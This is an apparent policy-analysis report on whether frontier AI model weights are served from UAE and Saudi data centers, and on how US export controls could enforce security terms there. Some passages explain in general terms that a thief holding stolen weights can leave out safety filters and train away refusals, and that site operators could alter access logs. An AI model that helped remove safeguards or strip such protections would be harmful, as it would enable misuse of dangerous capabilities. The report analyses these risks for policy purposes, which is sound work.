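The government pilot that checks food imports uses this service, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). That is better evidence than the earlier reports that the pilot's chips were in the UAE, because the service has a published list of models.

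The list is incomplete evidence of which models are in the country because it covers only customers who ask OpenAI to keep their requests there. A request with no chosen region can go to any data center OpenAI uses, and OpenAI does not publish which models it loads at each one. The list can also be out of date. Mint's *OpenAI goes local in India, enables in-country GPT-6 Luna API inference* (2026) reported a November 12 launch, but OpenAI's guide still listed India as storage-only eleven days later.

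OpenAI has not named the data center that hosts the UAE service. Stargate UAE probably had not opened when the service began in August, so the service more likely runs in another company's data center, perhaps Microsoft's or G42's.

### OpenAI models on Microsoft's machines

Microsoft may have had closed weights in the country earlier. In a November 2025 post, Brad Smith wrote that Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. This seems to mean that the chips run those models, so Anthropic's weights would have been in the UAE too. But Microsoft can also route requests from Dubai to models running in other countries, so the post is weaker evidence than OpenAI's list.

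Reports about individual customers do not show whether frontier weights will be stored in the Gulf. The oil company ADNOC built its ENERGYai system on Microsoft's cloud with OpenAI models, according to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, but the cloud region is not public. ENERGYai also runs a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ADNOC's own records. At one byte per parameter, that model would fill about a quarter of one GB300 chip's memory. Its theft would hurt ADNOC far more than it would hurt the United States.

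Core42 also serves some OpenAI models, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s G42 Launches OpenAI Models Globally via Core42 Cloud Platform*. These models are open-weight, so Core42 is selling only the computing, and OpenAI is not transferring secrets to an Emirati company.

### The ADNOC agreement of November 2, 2026

ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 signed a multi-year partnership during Sam Altman's visit to Abu Dhabi. Several reports said that ADNOC would be the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "Frontier" technology. According to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*, OpenAI Frontier is a product for coordinating AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Frontier is not itself a model, and the agreement does not by itself put a frontier model in the UAE.

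ADNOC plans to start with two uses. OpenAI's models will combine decades of data from thousands of wells to draft plans for whole oil fields, and a group of agents will continuously forecast supply, prices and margins to value each barrel before anyone pumps it. ADNOC already gives ChatGPT to more than 40,000 employees.

The companies agree that the models will run in the country, but the reports differ on who will provide the machines.

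| Account | Where the models will run |
|---|---|
| ADNOC's post on X | "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE" |
| ADNOC's statement, as reported in Brazil | All frontier-model inference and processing of industrial data on sovereign infrastructure in the UAE, with G42's support |
| Entrepreneur Middle East | G42's "sovereign AI infrastructure" |

The three accounts are, in order, The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, TNOnline's *Estatal de petróleo dos Emirados Árabes faz parceria com OpenAI*, and Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026).

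If G42 only supplies a building and chips, OpenAI's engineers could still control the software and the keys. If Core42 runs the servers as a cloud service, G42's administrators could reach the weights unless confidential computing stopped them. G42, rather than an American company, would then be operating machines that hold a closed American model. It is unclear from the reports which arrangement applies.

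ADNOC's promise also goes further than OpenAI's standard terms. OpenAI guarantees only that inference runs on chips in the UAE, and says that other work, such as routing requests and extracting text from documents, may happen abroad. Either ADNOC has a special contract or its statement is too broad.

Taken literally, the promise to run all frontier models in the country would require OpenAI either to put Astra in the UAE or to leave ADNOC without it. Inception42, the G42 subsidiary in the ADNOC deal, also signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to spread OpenAI's technology across government, business and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). A customer with a five-year agreement will expect newer models than GPT-5.5 long before the agreement ends.

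As part of the ADNOC deal, OpenAI will also help improve the oil company's cybersecurity through an initiative called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's hacking-related abilities through a program with a similar name, Daybreak, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. It is unknown whether ADNOC will get Astra this way, and OpenAI could provide it from the United States if ADNOC allowed that.

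Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, when it signed, OpenAI was also seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors in a round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. The Abu Dhabi state is thus OpenAI's customer, prospective investor and, through G42, landlord. That gives OpenAI a reason to agree when Abu Dhabi asks for its newest model.

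### How many copies the approved chips could hold

In November 2025, Washington approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, and each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, according to the company's specifications. As an illustration, a developer might want to serve a model with a trillion parameters, a round number used here because the leading labs do not publish the size of their models.

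1. Dividing 35,000 chips by 72 gives about 486 racks.
2. One rack has 72 × 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 20.7 terabytes.
3. A trillion parameters take 1 terabyte at one byte each, or 2 terabytes at two bytes each.
4. The chips also need memory for the conversations in progress. If those took half the rack, about 10 terabytes would remain for weights.
5. One rack could therefore hold ten copies of the model at one byte per parameter, or five at two bytes.

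A model ten times larger would still fit in one rack at one byte per parameter, but barely. Serving a frontier model to one ministry might take a handful of the 486 racks, and a chip limit would have to be extremely low to prevent even one copy from being stored there.

Training needs far more chips. A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real run might sustain a third of that. The table shows how long a run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the January 2025 export rule, would take.

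| Chips | Basis for the number | Racks | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | G42's approval of November 2025 | 486 | 13 months |
| 70,000 | Estimate for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts | 972 | 6.5 months |
| 350,000 | The same ratio applied to the full gigawatt | 4,861 | 6 weeks |

Training a frontier model would be slow on the first phase, but the full cluster would be well suited to it. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that the whole 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (quoted by Combs in *UAE chip deal*). Having too few chips might keep training out of the Gulf for a year or two, but it cannot keep out finished weights. Only a decision by a developer or a government could keep those out.

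### Whether OpenAI serves GPT-6 Astra from the UAE

Astra is the hardest case for deciding whether to store frontier weights in the Gulf. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest on its scale. OpenAI first released it to select customers, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "safety has to become our top priority", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

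The safeguards in that release would do little against a thief who had the weights. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, which the thief would leave out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but the thief could undo much of it with modest further training. Stealing Astra's weights would therefore give the thief the version that OpenAI does not let the public use.

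Astra is probably not in the UAE today. It was missing from OpenAI's UAE list in late November, and OpenAI offered its fastest mode only to customers who chose US processing or no region. A customer who chooses no region could in principle get an answer from Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI would gain little by loading its most sensitive model at a small foreign site for that purpose.

OpenAI has not explained why, but security is one possible reason. Customers in Europe, but not the UAE, could keep requests to the newer GPT-6.1 Sol in their region. The UAE is also the only region for which OpenAI's guide mentions an additional approval, although that is a check on the customer and might have nothing to do with weights.

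An ordinary gradual launch would explain the same facts. OpenAI's UAE service also lacks image generation and improved memory, which would not put weights at greater risk. India received only GPT-6 Luna at first, and OpenAI has not suggested that it distrusts India. The UAE also gained GPT-5.5 within about two months of the service's launch. A gradual launch seems the better explanation for most of the gap, but it may not fully explain Astra.

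Future releases should show whether OpenAI is delaying all its models in the UAE or withholding those with dangerous capabilities. If it runs six to nine months behind there, Astra will arrive between March and June 2027. If it has a rule about dangerous capabilities, GPT-6.1 Sol might arrive but Astra would not. A delay protects a lead over competitors, but a model that can break into computer networks is still dangerous after a more capable one is released.

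### What the developers' own policies require

The 2025 versions of four leading developers' safety policies asked for the following.

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, set a security standard at its third safety level that covered criminal groups and corporate spies. It left out state programs that specifically target Anthropic.
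- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for a model that gives significant help with hacking and SL4 for one that could automate AI research.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework aimed to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker.

All four based their requirements on the model's abilities, and none had a separate standard for data centers abroad. Anthropic came closest to addressing this, because it had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's facilities, which might have different safeguards.

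Three of the four policies left a gap that matters more in the Gulf than in the United States. SL2 does not cover insiders or state agencies, xAI promised nothing against states, and Anthropic excluded state programs aimed at it. In Texas that means accepting some risk from a foreign intelligence service working at a distance, while in Abu Dhabi the state is closer to the data center because its national security adviser chairs the landlord's parent company. There are still reasons to ignore geography. A control such as sealed weights should work in any building, and a company that published a list of distrusted countries would offend customers and perhaps its own government.

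These policies would therefore not stop OpenAI, Google or xAI from putting a highly capable model in the Gulf if the company judged that the site met its usual standard. xAI, which plans a site in Saudi Arabia, had the weakest commitment to defend against the attacker that matters most there.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed the danger more directly than the policies do. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that less democratic governments with large data centers could in principle expropriate them and use the AI inside, though he worried about this less than about China. His warning did not commit Anthropic to any location for storing Claude's weights. Anthropic also defended the January 2025 export rule, which Microsoft and Nvidia opposed, but the part of its argument that Combs reported was about chip smuggling.

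Since 2025, Google has sold a version of its Gemini model that runs on servers in a customer's own building, with confidential computing to protect the weights. Google is evidently willing to run a closed model in someone else's building, although this doesn't show which countries it would accept.

### The case for local copies and the case for remote access

Demand for local serving is strongest among organizations with rules about where their data may go. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that such requirements are spreading through government, healthcare and financial services in the UAE. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* makes the same point about assurance that processing never leaves the country. OpenAI charges API customers 10% more for data residency on models released since March 2026, so it evidently expects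 some of them to pay for it.

Speed is a weaker reason to store weights in the Gulf. Light in optical fiber takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt and back, and about 115 to Virginia and back. Real cables take longer routes, perhaps doubling those times. Few users would notice the delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write. Live conversation is the main exception, but OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Live, its newer live service, to workspaces that keep inference in the UAE.

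The campus's promoters also hope to serve countries nearby. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* describes a plan to offer fast service to Africa and India. Khaleej Times reported that Ambassador Al Otaiba said the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. But the same kind of data rules that create demand in the UAE reduce demand from abroad. An Indian bank that must process its data in India can't use a server in Abu Dhabi to do so, and OpenAI now offers such customers a model in India.

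Electricity may be the better commercial argument for storing frontier weights in the Gulf. New AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, according to Zanon, while state-owned companies in the UAE plan power stations and data centers together. If OpenAI is short of computing capacity everywhere, it will want to use a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi to serve customers worldwide. Leaving its best model off those chips would then limit its ability to serve them.

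Remote access would avoid nearly all the risk to the weights. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could send its requests to Virginia or Frankfurt, and the developer would not have to trust a local data center, its guards or its landlord. The service would also keep running if Iran struck the UAE. When Altman was in Abu Dhabi in November, ExxonMobil and Chevron had just canceled their executives' trips for security reasons.

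If the UAE relied on remote access, it could be cut off as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026. Storing the weights locally would not fully remove that risk, because a developer that keeps the decryption keys in the United States can still turn off a model in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI's most sensible option is probably to run older and smaller models in Abu Dhabi and send requests that need Astra to the United States when the customer's rules allow it. OpenAI would lose some flexibility and some customers, but it could still fill the chips, because the local models could handle much of ChatGPT's everyday use. This would stop working if the models that customers consider ordinary also became dangerous to lose, and GPT-5.5 may already be close to that point.

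### How confident the evidence allows one to be

These are rough estimates from the public record at the end of November 2026.

| Statement | Estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed OpenAI model are in the UAE now | Over 95% | OpenAI could be describing its service wrongly |
| Astra's weights are in the UAE now | 5% to 10% | OpenAI does not publish what it loads where |
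| A model that is on the frontier at the time will be served from the UAE by the end of 2027 | About 60% | War, a US restriction or a capability rule at OpenAI could prevent it |
| A model that is on the frontier at the time will be served from Saudi Arabia by the end of 2027 | About 20% | xAI's plan is vague and its chips still need licenses |
| An American developer will train a frontier model in the Gulf by the end of 2027 | About 5% | The full Stargate cluster could open early and stay in one place |

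The estimate of whether a frontier model will be served from the UAE depends most on OpenAI's product decisions over the next year. Five-year customer deals, a possible Emirati investment and scarce computing capacity all give OpenAI reasons to send newer models there. No published American rule discourages this, and the developers' policies do not mention the UAE. The main restraint is OpenAI's own caution about Astra.

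Outsiders can more easily confirm that a model is stored in the Gulf than that it isn't. If OpenAI adds Astra to its UAE list, that will show the model is there, but even if it never does, Astra might still be answering other customers' requests from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could remove that doubt by naming the models it will not load outside the United States, which would reveal nothing useful to a thief.

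## How the United States could enforce its terms

If model weights leak from a Gulf data center, the United States can fine companies, prosecute people and stop chip sales, but it cannot get the weights back. Enforcement therefore protects weights mainly by deterring theft and by catching poor security before anyone exploits it. A chip license with conditions suits that purpose best, but under the July 2026 UAE rule, the companies most likely to run the Emirati sites no longer need one.

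### What each lever can do

| Lever | Who uses it | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Effect after weights are stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions | BIS | A breach, or a change of policy | Days, for chips not yet shipped | Stops the buyer's next chips |
| Visits and audits | BIS's officer, with local cooperation | A tip or a routine check | Days to months | May establish what happened |
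| Civil penalties | BIS | A breach of export rules | Often years | Fines the company or bars it from American goods |
| Criminal penalties | The Justice Department | A willful breach, or theft of trade secrets | Years | Punishes anyone it can arrest |
| Withholding chips, software and support | BIS | A national security judgment | Days to order, months or years to hurt | Limits the site's growth |
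| Letting an approval lapse | BIS, by doing nothing | The date, April 6, 2027 | Fixed | Limits G42's growth |
| US law over American operators | BIS, the courts and Congress | An order, lawsuit or subpoena | Days for an order | Can force the operator to act or explain |

An export license is the most flexible of these tools. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and the license's conditions still bind the buyer after the chips arrive. BIS can therefore require a small fix, such as new locks or a different contractor, without ending the relationship.

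Visits work better for chips than for weights. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 17,500 servers, by the estimate used earlier, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. But if 1% of the servers on the inventory were missing, checking 300 entries at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To detect copying of weights, the officer would have to read the access and network logs, which the site's operator keeps and could alter.

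The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $500 million shipment, the limit would be $1 billion. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties apply only to breaches of export rules, though, and copying weights is no longer a breach unless a license or a BIS letter makes it one.

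Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as the Economic Espionage Act, which punishes stealing trade secrets for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison. When the theft happens abroad, the act applies only if the offender is an American citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under American law, or if someone took a step toward the theft in the United States. A foreign technician who copied weights in Abu Dhabi on a superior's orders might be out of reach, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE. G42 would come under the act if it incorporated in an American state, which is the weakest version of becoming a "U.S. company."

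BIS can withhold chips without proving a breach. It can write to Nvidia and require a license for sales to a named customer, remove a company from the approved list, or put it on the Entity List, which usually cuts off software, spare parts and technical help too. BIS could remove G42 from the approved list as quickly as it added the company, without public comment.

Halting chip exports would take effect slowly, because installed chips keep running and Nvidia says they have no kill switch. If 5% of a site's chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 77% would still work after five years, which would be more than enough to run a stolen model.

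The November 2026 rule added some threats, but all of them concern Chinese use of rented computing, so a host that took weights for itself would not trigger them. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a license. Commerce could also respond to a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

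Letting G42's approval lapse is the only enforcement option that requires no action from officials. It is also easier to use than the others because officials would not have to accuse a close partner of anything. But the expiry date is unrelated to how well G42 behaves, and BIS can use this option only once unless it renews the approval for another fixed period. The lapse would not affect the armed forces or the eight American companies.

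EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests that Washington may want a stake in G42, since the administration has taken one in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel. No official appears to have proposed a golden share in G42 with a veto over who operates the servers, but it would be stronger than any lever in the table because officials could use it before a breach.

Washington has the most power over American operators. OpenAI and Oracle have executives, assets and most of their business in the United States, and their staff abroad remain subject to some American rules. For example, according to Covington, an Oracle engineer in Abu Dhabi would need a license to help train a model for a Chinese company if the engineer knew the model would serve military intelligence. BIS can also order a developer to stop exporting a model, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The developer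 can then cancel its decryption keys within minutes. These measures all depend on an American company running the machines, which BIS did not require in July.

### A breach, with and without a license

Suppose that in January 2027 BIS's officer visits a hall in Abu Dhabi where G42 runs servers for an American developer. Door records show that six maintenance contractors who had never passed security screening spent a night there, and login records show that someone used an administrator's account on servers that held decrypted weights. Nobody knows whether they copied anything.

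The U.S. response depends on how G42 got the chips. The first column below assumes a license whose conditions allow visits, admit only screened staff and require G42 to report breaches. These conditions are illustrative because the terms of the real licenses are secret, but CSIS found that the requirements G42 listed in 2024 included notifying BIS of noncompliance.

| Question | Chips under a license with conditions | License-free chips under the July 2026 rule |
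|---|---|---|
| Can the officer get in? | Yes, or G42 is in breach | Only if G42 or the Emirati authorities agree |
| Did anyone break a US export rule? | Yes, the screening condition | Probably not, because BIS set no standard for staff |
| What records must G42 provide? | Whatever the license specifies, such as access logs | Records of the shipment, but not of who logged in |
| What can BIS do that week? | Suspend the license and demand a fix | Strike G42 from the list, or require suppliers by letter to apply for licenses |
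| Can BIS fine G42? | Yes | Not for the access itself |
| What happens to the weights? | The developer cancels its keys and looks for unusual outgoing traffic | The same |

A license lets an enforcement official open a case over the six contractors and settle it with a fine and new procedures. Without one, BIS has only large responses, each of which would require senior officials to declare publicly that G42 was no longer trusted.

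The threat of losing all future chips probably frightens G42 more than a fine would in the case of a proven theft. The threat is less convincing for a maintenance crew's lapse like this one, because Washington is unlikely to cut off a wartime partner over it, and G42 knows that. Inspectors are also most likely to find lapses of this kind, since a careful thief would not leave them.

The result would be much the same if the contractors worked for a Chinese company. The July rule kept the controls on chips used for Chinese companies, but according to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for" to include cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing. The November limit on Chinese customers also depends on the amount of computing, and someone who logs in for a few hours to copy a file uses hardly any.

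The license column may no longer apply to any of G42's chips if Just Security is right that the July rule ended the conditions on earlier shipments. It still applies to Humain's chips if Commerce's unpublished conditions cover access to the servers.

In either case, the developer would have to decide whether to treat the model as stolen. If the traffic records were complete and showed no large transfer, it might reasonably conclude that no one had copied the weights out over the network, though a contractor could still have carried them out on a drive. If it could not rule out theft, the most useful step would be to reduce the harm, for instance by warning software makers about flaws the model could find, and none of the US government's enforcement tools would help with that.

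### Secret terms and a small inspectorate

Secrecy weakens enforcement because only the parties can recognize a breach. An Oracle technician who saw unscreened workers in a server hall might not know that a license forbade it, and neither reporters nor most members of Congress could tell. This is a good reason to accept the Middle East Institute's call to publish Commerce's security and reporting requirements. The institute made a commercial argument for publication, but public terms would also be harder for a company to dispute.

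Commerce could easily publish some terms, because it has done so elsewhere. In a January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, BIS required the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. When Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar in November 2026, Commerce announced that up to 200,000 would go to data centers owned by American companies and the rest to the state company QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Commerce could publish similar terms on who may own or operate each part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

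BIS does not appear to have said how many people it assigns to Gulf data centers. Its officer in the UAE already has a large job preventing diversion through one of the world's busiest trading hubs. Reading server logs also takes different skills from tracing shipments.

BIS also estimated in the Federal Register that the July rule would mean about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving applicants 25 hours and $950 in total. That saving is trivial compared with the value of the chips. Not all of those applications would have been for chips, but each one would have let BIS ask questions and set conditions.

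Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, is an example of how BIS handles a hard case. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a New York Times account that Commerce agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, after the matter had become a public scandal. Commerce may have had good reasons to wait while prosecutors worked. But Megaspeed is a private company, and an investigation of a company controlled by a friendly government's security adviser could take even longer.

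BIS may not control its own policy either. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

The law firm also said that a data center accused of breaking the November rule could defend itself in court by citing BIS's earlier actions. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

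### Why punishing the UAE would be expensive

An American inspector cannot enter a building in Abu Dhabi against the government's wishes. Sheikh Tahnoon, the official best placed to arrange or delay a visit, also controls the company under inspection. In 2022 BIS announced that it would begin restricting a company if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, and would move to add the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Evidence that a file was copied could be lost in those four months, and BIS would find it hard to apply the policy to a country that is fighting on the American side.

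The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official said this convinced the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally. The United States also wants to keep its bases there, which have become more important since the war began.

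Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but said this did not mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". His distinction is right for model weights, because military cooperation is evidence about the UAE's intentions toward Iran but provides little evidence about physical security, contractors or what an Emirati official might do with an American model.

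The financial ties also make punishment costly. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and owns stakes in American AI developers. G42's investors include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington and would lose money if G42 lost its chips. An American developer could be reluctant to report a breach at a site whose owners include its shareholders.

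Outsiders cannot tell how far chip access is linked to investment or basing rights. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that "we don't know what all of the considerations are". If officials have privately traded one for the other, they will be slower to suspend chip access over a security lapse.

### The World Liberty Financial stake

Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, Trump reported $263 million from the sale, one of the largest parts of his 2025 income, according to Hindustan Times.

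Democrats say the investment is a major conflict of interest for American foreign policy. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California said "it smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme" and questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. Kessler replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He defended the July rule as "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

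No public evidence shows that the United States issued the chip rule in exchange for the investment. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration, and the war gave the White House a separate reason to reward them. But Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, so it does not rule out instructions from more senior officials.

The stake could weaken enforcement even if nobody made a bargain. An official who found a breach at G42 would have to recommend punishing a company controlled by a man whose investment brought the president a large payment. The official might reasonably expect little support and settle the matter quietly or leave it alone. Kessler would also have to admit that something had gone wrong with a policy he has praised. Publishing the security terms would help, because officials would find it harder to overlook a breach that other people could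 recognize.

### Whether dependence on American chips is enough

Defenders of the Gulf deals rely less on contracts than on U.S. control of the chip supply. The Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that the approvals would keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows. It also noted that advanced chips are soon outperformed by the next generation. A buyer that wants to stay competitive must therefore keep buying, and Washington can refuse each new purchase.

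G42's November 2025 license covered only about 1.4% of the chips that the full 5-gigawatt campus would need. Losing future supply would therefore hurt the host far more than any fine.

The threat of refusing more chips deters secret copying of model weights less well than it deters open seizure, because Washington would first have to detect the theft. License conditions on logs, visits and reporting could provide the evidence. Dependence on American chips works much better alongside detailed license terms than as a replacement for them, though defenders sometimes treat it as one.

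The threat to cut off chips must also be believable. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. That is about 25 times the number approved for G42, though the chips for China were less powerful. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved. Even so, an Emirati official could reasonably doubt that an administration willing to sell to China would cut off an ally for a security failure.

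Finally, using the threat often would weaken it. In the Townhall opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman writes that when Congress put commercial satellites under missile-style export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same for AI chips, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those domestic shipments do not show that Huawei could supply a Gulf campus. If it could, Abu Dhabi would have less to fear from an American refusal. But the satellite example is an argument against broad restrictions on buyers who have done nothing wrong, and a narrow penalty for a proven breach would give other customers little reason to switch suppliers.

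### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of the main chip bills as of December 3, 2026. Their best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which negotiators were still revising. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reviews the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The Senate's version included three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

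| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the Gulf sites | Status on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted | Would cover chips sent to any foreign country, apparently including license-free ones | In the Senate's defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block advanced chip sales to countries such as China | Could limit Chinese use of Gulf data centers | In the Senate's defense bill, with revised text circulating |
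| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop supplying chipmaking equipment to China | None directly | In the Senate's defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to rented computing | Would put the November 2026 rule on firmer legal ground | Not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American chip buyers first | Could have delayed Gulf orders | Dropped from the defense bill in late 2025 |

The scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed gave the bills new momentum. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in closed-door testimony on December 1 that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Two days later, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of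 the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of the bills estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He has an interest in sounding hopeful, but the leaders of both parties in the House had also voiced support. The administration had not endorsed the bills, but it had commented on the drafts and added its own provisions on overseas data centers.

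The Chip Security Act would matter most in the Gulf because it would restore a duty that the July rule left out. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

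The bill would still give BIS little help with the six contractors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. On-site audits are one of about four methods in that version, and Commerce could instead choose a location signal, which would not reveal whether weights had been copied. The audits would be "periodic", but Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Her point applies even more strongly to weights, since altering a log is easier than hiding a rack of servers.

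Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027, eight months after G42's approval is due to expire. Judging by descriptions from their supporters and the press, none of the bills covers model weights.

Congressional inquiries could do more than the bills to reveal the Gulf terms. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Their leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip exports, and House Democrats are already examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Most of this attention is on China, while requests about the Gulf deals have been narrower, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

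Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the China licensing records public. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the responsible committees can obtain confidential licensing information, and a full committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. A committee could use the same power to publish the security conditions that Commerce set for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and could ask BIS whether anyone has checked them.
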